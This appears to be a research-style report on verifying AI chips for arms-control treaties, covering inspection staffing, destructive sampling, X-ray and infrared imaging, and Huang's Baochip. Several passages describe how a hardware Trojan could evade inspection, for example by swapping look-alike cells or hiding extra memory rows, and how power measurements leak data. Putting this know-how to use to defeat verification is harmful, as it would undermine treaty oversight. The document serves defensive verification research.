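Harack and colleagues expect inspectors to pose little threat to the Prover's secrets, unless they plant devices. An inspector walking through a data centre can see the layout of the building, the equipment and the connections, which she is there to check, but not a model's parameters or training data. By comparison, the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 let American and Soviet inspectors into each other's missile sites, after long negotiations over what they could examine. Mittelsteadt makes a similar point about weapons, that inspectors can learn little about how a chip works by looking at it, whereas they have to read the code to inspect software.

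This reasoning applies to what inspectors can see and hear, but not to all their instruments. Harack and colleagues note that someone who measures a GPU's power use a thousand times a second can extract data from it, so the Prover would have to restrict the meters. The reasoning is also weaker if the hall is on a military base, where the inspector might notice other things. Harack and colleagues advise states to keep AI hardware away from sensitive sites where possible.

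The number of chips is a harder limit. At the pace of the example, a pair of inspectors would open 32 servers in an eight-hour day and see 256 GPUs. Seeing each of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips once a year would take about 360 pairs, or 720 people, working 220 days a year, not counting travel. An inspectorate of that size would be large but not impossible. Monthly visits would take more than 8,600 people, and operators would have to open their servers repeatedly. Harack and colleagues conclude that frequent full inspections are infeasible. They would have inspectors check a data centre when it enters the scheme, re-examine small parts of it after repairs or when the Verifier demands it, and make random visits.

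The Verifier can also reduce travel by having chips sent to the inspectors. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* proposes choosing serial numbers at random and giving the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby American embassy or trade office. An owner who had smuggled them abroad would struggle to get them back in time. Inspectors can also check chips over live video, telling the staff where to point the camera. Because AI can now generate convincing false video in real time, they also ask the staff to do something unexpected, such as holding up a code. The paper rates video as less effective than a visit.

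Politics may limit the number of inspections more than staffing does. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a comprehensive nuclear test ban, while the United States wanted seven (Daley 2026, *Proving the Negative*). If an AI treaty allowed so few, the Verifier would have to rely on seals, cameras and records for routine counting, and save its inspections for sites where these gave it reason for suspicion.

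## Checking chips by destroying a sample

Inspectors who can open servers and trace cables still cannot see the circuits inside a GPU. A laboratory has to delayer the chip to see them, which destroys it. The Verifier can therefore delayer only a sample of the chips and has to infer from it whether the rest are sound. Unlike test programs, delayering can reveal a dormant Trojan.

### From a packaged chip to a circuit

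The laboratory first removes the package to expose the die. It then photographs each layer of the die and removes it to expose the next. Technicians can remove material by grinding, with chemicals, or with a beam of ions that knocks atoms off the surface. Metal and insulator wear away at different speeds, so the surface is hard to keep flat across a whole die, and a single photograph may show parts of two layers.

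Chip companies already destroy samples of their own products to find faults. *Material analysis of Cu endpoint detection for advanced node PFIB delayering* (Haimson, Dessolier and colleagues) describes delayering with xenon ions as a standard industry technique, but says that the density of chips beyond the 3-nanometre node makes precise delayering much harder. The researchers work for Annapurna Labs, Amazon's chip design company, and for the microscope maker Thermo Fisher.

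The features are too small to see with visible light, so the laboratory uses a scanning electron microscope, which sweeps a narrow beam of electrons across the surface and measures the electrons that come back from each point. Each image covers a tiny area, so software has to stitch thousands together. More software then traces the wires, recognises the standard cells and produces a netlist, a list of all the cells and their connections. Botero, Wilson and colleagues (2021), in *Hardware Trust and Assurance through Reverse Engineering*, call the current practice tedious and expensive, partly because people still do some of the image processing by hand, but say it is sometimes the only foolproof way to detect tampering by a foundry. Methods that leave the chip intact either need a particle accelerator or show less detail, according to Dorschel and colleagues.

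The Verifier also needs a trusted reference, which engineers call "golden", to compare the images with. This is usually the layout that the design house sent to the foundry. Baker and colleagues divide the comparison into two questions: whether the chip matches the layout, and whether the layout matches the declared circuit. The Verifier can answer the second by extracting the circuit from the layout, or by running the design software again to see whether it produces the same layout. The software may use 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores for a single design, and it may not give the same result twice. Neither comparison reveals a Trojan that a dishonest designer included in the declared circuit.

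If the Verifier only wants to know whether the chip contains the right cells, the laboratory can image one layer instead of dozens. The cells are at the bottom of the chip, so the laboratory can remove the silicon from the back and photograph them without touching the wiring above. This method would miss an attacker who changed only the upper wiring.

### A public test on four chips

In *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023), Puschner, Moos and colleagues tried this shortcut on four chips, made at the 90, 65, 40 and 28-nanometre nodes. Moos had designed the chips during his doctoral research, so the team had both the chips and their layouts. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* explains that nobody could add a Trojan to a finished chip, so Moos changed the layout files instead. The unaltered chips then differed from the files wherever he had made a change, just as altered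 chips would differ from the original files. The colleagues who searched for the differences did not know what they were or where.

Each chip had ten changes at random positions. Four made it look as if someone had put a working cell in place of a filler cell, which occupies a gap in the circuit and does no computing. The other six made it look as if someone had replaced one working cell with another. The four chips held about 3.4 million cells in total, so the searchers were looking for about one changed cell in every 85,000.

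The researchers ground the back of each chip with a computer-controlled mill, dissolved more of the silicon with a chemical, and imaged the chip under a microscope. The stitched image was slightly skewed, so they had to adjust the coordinates before matching each cell in the image to one in the layout. To find added cells, their software looked for vias where the layout showed only filler. To find replaced cells, it compared each cell with an image of another cell with the same label.

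| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells on the chip | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 |
| Area examined | 2.09 mm² | 1.85 mm² | 1.05 mm² | 0.96 mm² |
| Changes found, out of 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 7 |
| False alarms | 136 | 6 | 15 | 360 |
| Imaging time | 34 hours | 23 hours | 53 hours | 36 hours |

The team found 37 of the 40 changes, including every added cell. The three they missed were all replaced cells on the 28-nanometre chip. The software also flagged 517 unchanged cells, about one in 6,600, and a person would have to check each one. Dust and debris caused 161 of these false alarms. On the smallest chip, one speck of dust or a hair can hide a whole row of cells, according to Ruhr University Bochum. The researchers expected better results from a clean room and a microscope designed for imaging chips.

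The test was blind, and other researchers can check it because the images, layouts and software are public. But it was easier than a real inspection. Puschner and colleagues assumed that the original layout contained nothing malicious, and the changes were random, whereas an attacker would choose the changes that are hardest to see.

### Cells that look alike

The three misses could have happened because the images were poor, which a better microscope would fix, or because some cells at the 28-nanometre node look alike, which a better microscope might not fix. Dorschel and colleagues re-examined the same images in 2026 to find out which.

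The method uses only the positions of the vias, which show up as bright dots in each picture. To build a pattern for each type of cell, the software lines up 50 examples and keeps only the vias that appear in most of them, so a flaw in one image does not affect the result. It then compares every cell on the chip with these patterns and flags a cell as suspicious if another type's pattern fits it clearly better than the pattern of the type named in the layout.

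This method found all 24 replaced cells, including the three that the first team had missed. It took about a day of computing on a laptop for the 28-nanometre chip, plus two to four hours of checking by a person. False alarms for replaced cells fell from 136 to 30 at 90 nanometres and from 343 to 91 at 28, but rose from 11 to 16 at 40. At 65 nanometres they rose from 6 to more than 5,000 because the software misidentified bright flaws in the images as vias. The researchers suggest using the old and new methods together because the two fail for different reasons.

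They then looked for changes that an attacker might prefer by comparing all pairs of cell types that have the same width but different functions. They scored each pair's similarity as the share of vias that coincide. For example, two types with 16 vias between them, 12 of which line up, score 0.75. The average score was between 0.35 and 0.37 at the three older nodes and 0.5 at 28 nanometres, so most pairs are easy to tell apart. But five pairs at 28 nanometres had identical via patterns, as did one pair at 90 and one at 40. The 65-nanometre library had no identical pair, though its closest pairs scored 0.97.

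Most of the look-alikes are opposites, such as an XOR gate and an XNOR gate, which outputs a 0 whenever the XOR gate outputs a 1. If the layout specifies one gate in a look-alike pair and the chip contains the other, the images still match the layout perfectly. The new method found every change in the 2023 test only because none of the random replacements involved such a pair.

Sharper images of the same kind would not distinguish these pairs, because their vias are in the same places. Some microscope techniques can show doping and might distinguish some of the pairs, but Dorschel and colleagues expect them to be costly and difficult to apply evenly across a whole die. An inspector with the layout may be able to use them only where they are needed, because the layout shows exactly where the cells with an identical twin are. By the researchers' count, there are about 9,600 of these cells on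 the 28-nanometre chip (0.7 per cent of the total), about 8,300 on the 90-nanometre chip and only 31 on the 40-nanometre chip.

Designers can avoid the problem with little effect on the chip. Dorschel and colleagues told the design software not to use the nine cell types that make up the five identical pairs at 28 nanometres. The resulting chip was 0.013 per cent larger, and its speed and power use each worsened by less than 0.05 per cent. An attacker can still put one of the nine types into the chip, but the inspector can see it because it will not match anything in the layout. The researchers also want the companies that create cell libraries to give each type a different via pattern.

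These precautions have to come before manufacture, so even taking a finished chip apart works much better if the design house chose cells that make inspection easier.

It is unclear how bad the problem is in the most advanced chips. Dorschel and colleagues predict that it gets worse as chips get denser, because the 28-nanometre library had much less variety in its via patterns than the older ones. But they studied only one library at each node, and 28 nanometres is many generations behind the 3-nanometre process used for NVIDIA's Rubin GPU.

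### How long an AI chip would take

Puschner and colleagues needed about 36 hours to image 0.96 square millimetres of a 28-nanometre chip, or 37 hours per square millimetre. Each of Rubin's two dies measures around 800 square millimetres. At that speed, one die would take 30,000 hours, or 3.4 years, and the whole GPU nearly seven years.

This estimate assumes that a single microscope runs day and night and photographs only the layer with the cells, and that the time depends only on the area. The team's other three chips took 12 to 50 hours per square millimetre. At those rates, a die would take 1.1 to 4.6 years. A 3-nanometre chip would probably take longer because its features are smaller. If the pixels had to be half as wide, there would be four times as many, and the estimate would rise from 3.4 years to almost 14.

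To check the wiring as well, the laboratory has to photograph the other layers. Baker and colleagues cite a figure of up to 100 layers for modern chips. Photographing every layer at the same speed would take about 340 years per die, though the upper layers have wider wires and need less detail.

ZEISS, the German optics company, sells a faster microscope that scans with 91 electron beams at once. The company says it covers a square centimetre in about three hours, with pixels 3.5 nanometres wide. At that speed, scanning one layer of an 800-square-millimetre die takes about a day.

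| What the laboratory photographs | One microscope at the speed of the 2023 test | One 91-beam microscope at ZEISS's stated speed |
|---|---|---|
| One layer of one die | 3.4 years | 1 day |
| One layer of a GPU with two dies | 6.8 years | 2 days |
| 100 layers of one die | 340 years | 100 days |
| One layer of a 1 mm² security block | 37 hours | 2 minutes |

The last column is probably optimistic because it relies on the manufacturer's figure and leaves out the time needed to remove layers and prepare samples. The machine is more than 1,200 times as fast as the one in the 2023 test, and its 91 beams explain only part of that. The rest presumably comes from spending less time on each point or using larger pixels, so the images may not be as good. Botero and colleagues add that multi-beam microscopes are scarce and cost several times as much as ordinary ones.

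In *Full Chip Backside Delayering of 10 nm Node Integrated Circuits*, DiBattista, Chivas and colleagues (2025) give some idea of how such a machine performs on a newer chip. They delayered 10-nanometre chips from the back with argon ions and photographed the layers with a ZEISS multi-beam microscope. They could make out individual vias, although features of this size were difficult to image with the microscope. Some areas wore away more slowly than their surroundings and kept material from the layer above. The contrast also varied along the metal wires, making them hard for conventional software to trace.

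Baker and colleagues suggest three ways to save time by working in parallel:

- **Across layers:** the laboratory takes as many copies of the chip as there are layers, strips each copy down to a different layer, and photographs them all at the same time.
- **Across chips:** it examines several sampled chips at once.
- **Within a layer:** it uses many electron beams, or perhaps cuts the chip into vertical slices and images the slices separately.

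With 100 multi-beam microscopes and 100 copies of the chip, the 100 days in the table shrink to one, plus preparation. This takes more equipment and destroys more chips. Splitting the layers among copies also assumes that every copy contains the same circuit, which is safe only if any attacker changed the layout or the masks, since that would alter every chip.

The Verifier can save far more time by photographing only the security block, which contains the chip's root of trust. If the block covers one square millimetre, an ordinary microscope can photograph a layer of it in about a day and a half. This might be enough when the Verifier only needs to trust the chip's signed statements, but it leaves the other 799 square millimetres of the die unchecked. The Verifier also has to trace the connections out of the block, because Baker and colleagues warn that the block could be a decoy.

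Analysts' time may limit inspections more than access to microscopes. The better detection method gave 91 false alarms on less than a square millimetre. At the same rate, a Rubin GPU would produce about 150,000. An analyst who spent half a minute on each would need around 1,260 hours for one GPU, or about eight months of full-time work. Cleaner samples and better software would reduce the number of false alarms, but a laboratory would need a very large reduction to examine hundreds of GPUs.

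### How many chips to destroy

The formula for sampling a Prover's records also works for chips. If someone has altered a fraction *f* of a large batch and the Verifier picks *n* chips at random, each pick is sound with a probability of about 1 − *f*, so the chance of picking at least one altered chip is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*.

If 1 per cent of the chips are altered, 300 samples give 1 − 0.99^300, or 95 per cent. A convenient rule for small fractions is that a 95 per cent chance takes about 3/*f* samples. The results for a batch of 100,000 chips are as follows:

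| Altered chips in the batch | Chance that 300 samples include one | Samples needed for a 95 per cent chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Almost 100 per cent | 29 |
| 1,000 | 95 per cent | 300 |
| 100 | 26 per cent | 2,950 |
| 10 | 3 per cent | 25,900 |
| 1 | 0.3 per cent | 95,000 |

The last two figures in the right-hand column are lower than the rule gives because a sample that large uses up much of the batch, so each unsuccessful pick makes the next one more likely to succeed.

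The 300 destroyed chips would cost $9 million at $30,000 each, the price used earlier for an H100, out of a batch worth $3 billion. Photographing only the cell layer of 300 Rubin-sized GPUs would take 20 multi-beam microscopes a month.

The formula assumes that the laboratory recognises every altered chip it examines. If it recognises an altered chip with probability *s*, the chance of catching the cheat falls to 1 − (1 − *sf*)^*n*. If 1 per cent of chips are altered and *s* is one half, 300 samples give a 78 per cent chance, and the Verifier needs about 600 to get back to 95 per cent.

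More samples help only if the laboratory's mistakes are independent. Dust lands in a different place on each chip, so a Trojan that dust hides on one chip will probably be visible on the next. But if every altered chip contains the same look-alike cells, and the laboratory cannot distinguish them from the originals, it will miss the Trojan every time. In that case *s* is zero, and destroying the whole batch would not reveal the Trojan.

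Spreading the layers over several copies can greatly increase the number of chips the Verifier needs. If the attacker's change is visible in only one of 100 layers, and the laboratory examines only one layer of each chip, it has a one in 100 chance of examining the right layer of an altered chip. By the same formula, the Verifier would then need about 30,000 chips instead of 300. This method therefore works well for finding a change that affects every chip, but very poorly for one that affects only a few.

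The laboratory might learn more from each chip by measuring its power use and timing before destroying it. If the chip proves sound, the laboratory can compare chips still in use with those measurements. Botero and colleagues doubt that this would reveal small Trojans, though, because random manufacturing differences and measurement noise can hide them.

### Letting the other side choose

All of these figures depend on the sample being random. If the manufacturer or the Prover could predict which chips the Verifier would destroy, it would make sure that those were sound. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (Bellemare, 2024) proposes secure chips whose buyers would not have to trust the manufacturer. It says that destructive inspection would have to be combined with "cut and choose", which is named after the way two children share a cake. One cuts it and the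 other chooses a piece. The first has a reason to cut fairly because she does not know which piece she will get.

The manufacturer delivers the whole batch of chips before anyone knows which ones the Verifier will destroy. The Verifier then chooses the sample, the laboratory takes it apart, and the remaining chips go into service if the sample is sound. A manufacturer that has altered some of the chips therefore cannot steer them away from the laboratory.

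In a treaty between rivals, neither side should control which chips are destroyed. The Prover might favour chips it knows to be sound, and the Verifier might favour chips it has tampered with, so that it can accuse the Prover of cheating. One solution is for each side to write down a secret number and give the other a sealed copy. They then open both copies, add the numbers, and use the total to start a public procedure that picks the serial numbers. If at least one side chose its number at random, neither could have predicted the result. The sealed copies stop either side from changing its number after seeing the other's.

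Both sides have to guard the batch in storage until the sample is chosen, and then guard the chosen chips on their way to the laboratory, so that nobody can swap them. Both sides should also be present when the laboratory takes the chips apart. Otherwise the Verifier could falsely claim to have found a Trojan, or the Prover could deny a real one, and the chips would already be destroyed. If the Prover fears that a supplier has planted something on the Verifier's behalf, it can draw a second random sample for its own laboratory.

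Replacement chips must also be sampled and destroyed, since a sound sample from one delivery doesn't show that the next delivery is sound. Checking a small delivery destroys a larger share of it, because the number of samples needed depends mainly on the fraction of chips altered and much less on the size of the batch. To have a 95 per cent chance of finding an alteration present in 1 per cent of the chips, the Verifier destroys 0.3 per cent of a batch of 100,000 chips, but about 26 per cent of a batch of 1,000. The Prover would do better to order its spare chips with the original batch and keep them under seal until it needs them.

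## Looking inside chips without destroying them

A Verifier would rather examine a chip without damaging it, so that the Prover can then switch it on. X-rays can show the wiring inside a chip in great detail, but so far only over tiny areas and with a machine the size of a building. A modified camera using infrared light can image a whole chip in minutes, but it blurs anything smaller than about a micrometre (a thousandth of a millimetre).

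### X-ray pictures without a lens

Laboratories have to delayer chips for the electron microscope because electrons barely penetrate the surface. X-rays go much deeper, but no X-ray lens can resolve structures a few nanometres wide. The Paul Scherrer Institute's *New X-ray world record* describes how physicists at this Swiss research centre use ptychography, in which a computer replaces the lens.

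The instrument aims a narrow X-ray beam at one spot on the chip. Metal and silicon scatter the X-rays, and the scattered waves overlap to form a diffraction pattern of bright and dark patches on a detector behind the chip. The detector records how strong the X-rays are at each point but not their phase (whether a wave arrives at its peak or its trough), and without the phase, many different structures could account for the same pattern.

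To narrow down the possible structures, the instrument moves the chip by less than the width of the beam, records another pattern, and repeats this across the whole area. The spots overlap, so each point on the chip contributes to several patterns. The computer starts with a guess at the structure, calculates the patterns it would produce, and adjusts the guess until it matches all the recorded ones. A wrong guess that fits one pattern will usually fail to fit the neighbouring ones. The instrument repeats the process with the chip turned to different angles, and the computer combines the views into a three-dimensional image, much as a hospital CT scanner does.

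All this works only if the waves in the beam are in step with each other, as in a laser. Such X-rays usually come from a synchrotron, a ring in which electrons travel at almost the speed of light and give off X-rays when magnets bend their path. *The Naked Chip* (Levi and Aeppli, 2022) describes the institute's synchrotron, the Swiss Light Source, as one of the 15 brightest yet built.

### From a cut-out pillar to a flat chip

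Levi, Aeppli and their colleagues bought a 22-nanometre Intel Pentium processor in a shop for about $50. Their X-rays penetrated only about 30 micrometres, so they cut out a pillar 10 micrometres wide and scanned it from all sides. The images they published in 2017 had a resolution of 14.6 nanometres, according to Physics World's *Researchers see inside integrated circuits at high resolution*. The X-rays left the pillar intact, but cutting it out ruined the chip.

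In *Three-dimensional imaging of integrated circuits with macro- to nanoscale zoom*, Holler, Odstrcil and Guizar-Sicairos (2019) used X-rays to image a chip without cutting it. A flat chip is too wide for X-rays to cross edge-on, so the team tilted the chip and rotated it about an axis perpendicular to its surface, which let the beam pass through at a slant from every side. This technique, called laminography, produced an overview of a larger area and close-ups of chosen regions. Paul Scherrer Institute's *3D imaging for planar samples with zooming* gives the resolution as 18.9 nanometres, on a chip from the 16-nanometre node. The team still had to polish the silicon on the back of the chip down to 20 micrometres so that enough X-rays could get through.

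Levi and Aeppli also compared a scanned chip with its design, as a Verifier would want to do. They put a small flaw into the design file for the lowest layer of wiring, and the mismatch with the scan was obvious. Puschner and colleagues also altered the design file in their electron-microscope test, but they ran the test blind.

For its next record, the institute went back to a cut-out pillar, this time less than 5 micrometres wide. Aidukas, Phillips and Diaz (2024), in *High-performance 4-nm-resolution X-ray tomography using burst ptychography*, reached a resolution of 4 nanometres on a commercial chip from the 7-nanometre node and made out individual transistors. The researchers had found that the beam wobbled slightly during each exposure, which blurred the pattern, so they took many short exposures at each spot, sorted them by beam position, and added up the ones that matched. The method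 also collected data 170 times as fast.

### How long a whole chip would take

The published scans covered very small areas. If an instrument worked at the same rates across one 800-square-millimetre die, half of an NVIDIA Rubin GPU, it would need the times in the last column:

| Scan | Resolution | Area and time | One 800 mm² die at this rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat 16 nm chip, overview | 500 nm | 0.3 mm square in 30 hours | 30 years |
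| Flat 16 nm chip, close-up | 19 nm | 40 µm square in 60 hours | 3,400 years |
| Pillar from a 7 nm chip | 4 nm | 5 µm circle in 40 hours | 186,000 years |
| The same pillar with a brighter beam (forecast) | 4 nm | 5 µm circle in 1 hour | 4,700 years |

The times for the flat chip come from Levi and Aeppli, who give the close-up's width but not its shape, so the table assumes a square. The times for the pillar come from Physics Today's *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips* (2024). Electron microscopes are slow too, but a laboratory can buy more of them, whereas adding a synchrotron means constructing another building.

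Levi and Aeppli expect brighter sources and better optics to eventually provide up to 10,000 times as many X-rays. Scanning the die at 19 nanometres would then take about four months, although this resolution may be too coarse for the finest wires on a 3-nanometre chip. Scanning a security block of one square millimetre would take less than four hours instead of more than four years. If X-rays ever become practical for checking leading-edge chips, they will probably be used on such blocks first.

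Forecasts in this field have been more optimistic than the results. In 2022 Levi and Aeppli thought that improvements over the next few years should make it possible to map entire chips within hours. In August 2024, Levi said in USC Viterbi's *Researchers demonstrate 3D x-ray imaging of integrated circuits* (2024) that, with a few upgrades, no real barrier remained to offering non-destructive reverse engineering of chips as a service. But a year later Aidukas, Phillips and colleagues, including Levi and Aeppli, wrote in *High-resolution, Data-driven 3D X-ray Imaging of Microchips using Ptychography* (2025) that such methods were still too slow for large-scale chip inspection.

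The equipment is improving, however. *Instrumentation for high-resolution 3D imaging via X-ray ptychography at the SLS* (Holler, 2026) reports that the Swiss Light Source has a new storage ring, and that the station used for this work has new optics and a fast shutter to cope with the stronger beam. Researchers at the Advanced Photon Source, an American synchrotron, warn in *Unlocking the potential of ptychographic imaging with upgraded coherent sources* (2024) that brighter rings will deliver their full gain in speed only if instruments and algorithms improve too. *The hard X-ray ptychography endstation at the Taiwan Photon Source* (Tsai, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes a new station in Hsinchu, where TSMC has its headquarters. The station has reached a resolution of 6.9 nanometres in two dimensions, on test patterns, nanoparticles and a biological sample.

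Recent work on commercial chips is more modest. *BeST* (2026) describes a scan of a 40-nanometre microcontroller at a synchrotron in Hamburg. The X-rays had about twice the energy of those in the first Swiss experiments, which helps them penetrate the chip, but the researchers still thinned it from the back and scanned only a selected region. *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* (2026) demonstrates a laboratory X-ray machine that can image features 160 nanometres wide without a synchrotron. According to that paper, chip companies have no good way to image their products in-house quickly and non-destructively at resolutions finer than 500 nanometres.

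### Whether the chip would still work

*Design of a 3000-pixel transition-edge sensor x-ray spectrometer for microcircuit tomography* (Szypryt, Bennett and colleagues, 2022) calls its tabletop X-ray method non-destructive because the measurement can be repeated, but it says that the chip stops working during preparation. A Verifier needs a stricter definition, under which the chip can go back into service.

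Thinning makes this difficult for a GPU. Its dies sit on a shared base of silicon beside stacks of memory, and X-rays that penetrate 30 micrometres could not get through the whole assembly. The Verifier would probably have to scan the bare dies before packaging, which requires access to the supply chain, and then guard them until packaging was complete.

The X-rays themselves may also damage the chip. Levi and Aeppli mention that too much exposure can deform a chip, and Aidukas and colleagues want to reduce the dose. The metals and silicon in the 2024 sample held up well enough for a sharp image, but X-rays can also trap electric charge in a transistor's insulating layers, which can make it fail without changing its shape. A brighter beam would shorten the scan but not necessarily reduce the dose, because a given level of detail still takes roughly the same number of X-rays.

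The premise from Harack and colleagues that nobody can completely image a working leading-edge chip still holds at the end of 2026, but it is weaker than it sounds. Physicists have imaged part of a flat chip without cutting it and resolved single transistors in a piece of a fairly modern one. They have not yet done both on the same chip, imaged a whole large die, or shown that a GPU still works after being scanned. The main obstacles are speed and sample preparation, and both could improve. Even a perfect scan would miss some Trojans, because X-ray ptychography does not show changes to the doping.

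### Infrared light through the back of the chip

Hardware engineer Andrew "bunnie" Huang objects to synchrotrons for another reason. The owner has to ship the chip there and back, and a dishonest courier could swap it on the return trip. Security engineers call this gap "time of check versus time of use". Destructive sampling has a wider gap, because the chips used in servers are never themselves examined.

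*Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon* (Huang, 2023) proposed a method for examining a chip that is already soldered to its circuit board. Silicon blocks visible light but becomes transparent in the infrared, at wavelengths between 1,000 and 1,100 nanometres. Ordinary camera sensors can detect some of this light with their infrared-blocking filter removed. The inspector shines an infrared lamp on the back of the chip, which faces upwards in many modern packages. The light passes through the silicon, reflects off the lowest layer of metal and returns to the camera. The image is about 100 times dimmer than one in visible light, but an exposure of a few seconds makes up for this.

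Huang later built a machine that scans whole chips automatically, at a few seconds per square millimetre. At that speed, scanning both dies of a Rubin GPU would take an hour or two. The wavelength limits the detail. Huang's sharpest images in 2023 had pixels about 1.1 micrometres wide, while a typical logic gate at the 28-nanometre node is 0.8 micrometres tall. According to *IRIS (Infra-Red, in situ) Project Updates*, a post on Huang's blog, bunniestudios, an inspector has a reasonable chance of counting every gate at 130 nanometres, and at 22 nanometres can rule out the addition of more than a couple of dozen flip-flops, the small circuits that each store one bit.

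Imaging reveals much less on a leading-edge chip. At Rubin's density, one square micrometre holds about 210 transistors, so an image could show large blocks and perhaps reveal that a die is the wrong model, but it could not show a small Trojan. The method also fails on chips with metal on the back, such as those that receive power from that side. When asked about such chips, Huang could think of no reliable check except X-ray ptychography.

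### Combining a picture with a self-test

Infrared inspection cannot show individual gates on most chips or the wiring in the upper layers, so Huang combines it with an electrical test. Most chips already contain a scan chain, which links their registers (groups of flip-flops) so that the factory can find defects. The tester loads a pattern of bits into the chain, lets the logic run, and reads out the result. With enough patterns, the tester can work out what the logic between the registers does.

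A scan chain alone is poor protection against an attacker, because the chip is testing itself. A Trojan could detect the test and give correct answers until the test ended. But it would need extra gates to recognise the test and to calculate both the correct and the false answers. Huang proposes making the test so complicated that any circuit able to fake it would be large enough to see in infrared. He estimates that the test must force an attacker to add dozens of gates at 22 nanometres and hundreds at the most advanced nodes.

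Dorschel and colleagues built a Trojan by exchanging cells without adding gates, so an infrared image would probably miss it. The electrical test might catch it, but only if the test patterns happened to exercise the altered logic. Huang accepts that the two methods together give high confidence rather than proof, and would like to find a mathematical guarantee.

The electrical test also depends on the manufacturer. Chip companies usually keep the test patterns secret, and they often disable the scan chain before sale because an attacker could use it to read the chip's contents. Huang suggests letting the buyer run the test once and then disable the chain permanently.

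### The Baochip-1x

The Baochip-1x is a security chip and small general-purpose computer that Huang helped design for this kind of inspection. Its package leaves the back of the silicon visible. TSMC manufactures the chip at the 22-nanometre node. In bunniestudios' *Baochip-1x*, Huang says he had handed out hundreds of early samples and expected to have a few thousand chips for sale from the first production run.

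The logic design is mostly public. Anyone can read and simulate the circuits that process data, so an inspector knows what should appear in the infrared image. The closed parts include the internal data bus, the USB interface, the voltage regulators and the circuits that connect to the pins. Huang compares them to wires, because data that enters at one end should leave the other unchanged. An inspector can test this from outside, but Huang admits that the test cannot rule out a backdoor.

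Huang could not pay for a chip of his own, so he put his processor into free space on one that the company Crossbar was already developing. Crossbar wanted a proprietary Arm processor, so the chip contains both processors, and which one is active determines the product. A Verifier would therefore have to confirm that the Arm processor stays off in a Baochip.

Huang also gives a commercial reason why few companies publish such designs. Banks and governments buy certified security chips, and certifiers give lower scores to chips whose flaws are easier to find. Publishing a design makes its flaws easier to find, so an open chip can score lower than an identical closed one.

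### How much memory could the chip hide?

A careful owner can clear malicious software from a chip by overwriting all its known memory at start-up and checking the contents, but the software could survive in memory that the owner does not know about. Huang explains in *On Reading SRAMs in IR Images, and Establishing Bounds on Trust* (bunniestudios, 2026) that a designer could add a few kilobytes of hidden memory to a chip like the Baochip without making it larger. The change in power consumption would be indistinguishable from ordinary differences between chips. The memory could also stay disconnected until it received a secret sequence of words, so software would almost never find it.

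An infrared image makes this much harder. Fast on-chip memory comes in rectangular blocks, each with circuits along its edges or centre that select addresses and amplify signals. Even the smallest block is far larger than a pixel, so an inspector can count the blocks and compare the total with the public design. On the Baochip, the two numbers match.

An attacker might instead enlarge one of the legitimate blocks. One block on the Baochip stores 1,024 words of 32 bits. Longer words would require extra columns, and each column's driver circuit is visible. Extra rows are harder to spot because the image does not show individual rows. Each row holds four words, so one extra row would add 128 bits, enough for a short secret key. But it would also raise the total to 1,028 words, and the block's address circuits can handle only 1,024. An attacker who can only order standard blocks from the factory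 would therefore need another level of address circuits, which Huang argues an inspector would notice.

Someone inside the factory could design a custom row and fit it into the chip. Huang thinks the chance of seeing this in an infrared scan is about even, higher at 22 nanometres, and certain at older nodes. An inspector who saw something odd could cut that chip open, destroying it, and examine it under an electron microscope. The attacker would also need to hide the logic that used the extra row.

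Huang estimates that an attacker could hide several kilobytes of memory in an uninspected chip, but only a few dozen bytes in an inspected one. After inspection, the owner can fill all the known memory with unpredictable data and read it back. If the chip returns everything correctly, almost no room remains for hidden software. This helps a Verifier check memory, but it could miss a Trojan that leaks a key through a few altered gates, because such a Trojan may not need any memory.

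### Chips that the owner configures

Before the Baochip, Huang built the Precursor, a pocket device for storing passwords, around a field-programmable gate array (FPGA). An FPGA leaves the factory as a large grid of general-purpose logic blocks, and its owner loads a file that connects them into a circuit, so nobody at the factory can know which blocks will hold the secret key. An attacker there would have to plant a Trojan that worked with circuits nobody had designed yet, and the owner could rearrange the circuit at any time.

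This protection has gaps. An attacker could target the parts that load the file and connect to the outside world, because those are fixed. The software that turns a design into a configuration file could also add something that isn't in the design. FPGAs are also slower and more expensive, because much of their silicon goes into making the connections adjustable. In one of Huang's experiments, a processor of the type used in the Baochip ran comfortably at 100 megahertz (MHz) on an FPGA, while the Baochip's version runs at 350 MHz. Huang moved to a dedicated chip mainly because of cost, and infrared inspection was meant to replace the assurance the FPGA had provided.

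### Must an inspectable chip be slower?

The Baochip is far less capable than an AI chip. The figures for NVIDIA's H100, which is two generations older than Rubin, come from its published specifications:

| | Baochip-1x | NVIDIA H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Node | 22 nm | 4 nm class |
| Clock speed | 350 MHz (main processor) | Up to about 2,000 MHz |
| Working memory | 2 megabytes | 80 gigabytes |
| Logic design | Mostly public | Confidential |

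The H100's clock is less than six times as fast as the Baochip's, which explains only a small part of the difference in performance. Most of the difference comes from thousands of arithmetic circuits working at once and from the memory that supplies them with data. A model with 100 billion parameters, at one byte each, would fill the working memory of nearly 48,000 Baochips.

However, the comparison exaggerates how much performance a chip must give up to be inspectable, because Huang did not design the Baochip to run AI models. Google's first Tensor Processing Unit, an AI chip that entered its data centres in 2015, is a fairer guide to what an older node can do. This 28-nanometre chip had 65,536 multipliers running at 700 MHz and could perform about 92 trillion operations per second. SiliconANGLE puts Rubin at 50 petaflops, more than 500 times as many, though on shorter numbers. Better design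 explains some of this gap, but a Prover would still need hundreds of the older chips to replace one Rubin, and they would probably use far more electricity.

The size of the penalty depends on how the Verifier inspects the chip. Infrared inspection imposes a large penalty because its wavelength is fixed, so transistors become harder to check as they are packed more densely. Huang points out that deliberately enlarging the gates does not solve this, because an attacker could still add small ones. Inspection by electron microscope imposes a much smaller penalty, since leaving out look-alike cells barely slows the chip. X-ray ptychography might eventually allow direct checks of fast chips, shifting the burden from the chip's design to the inspection.

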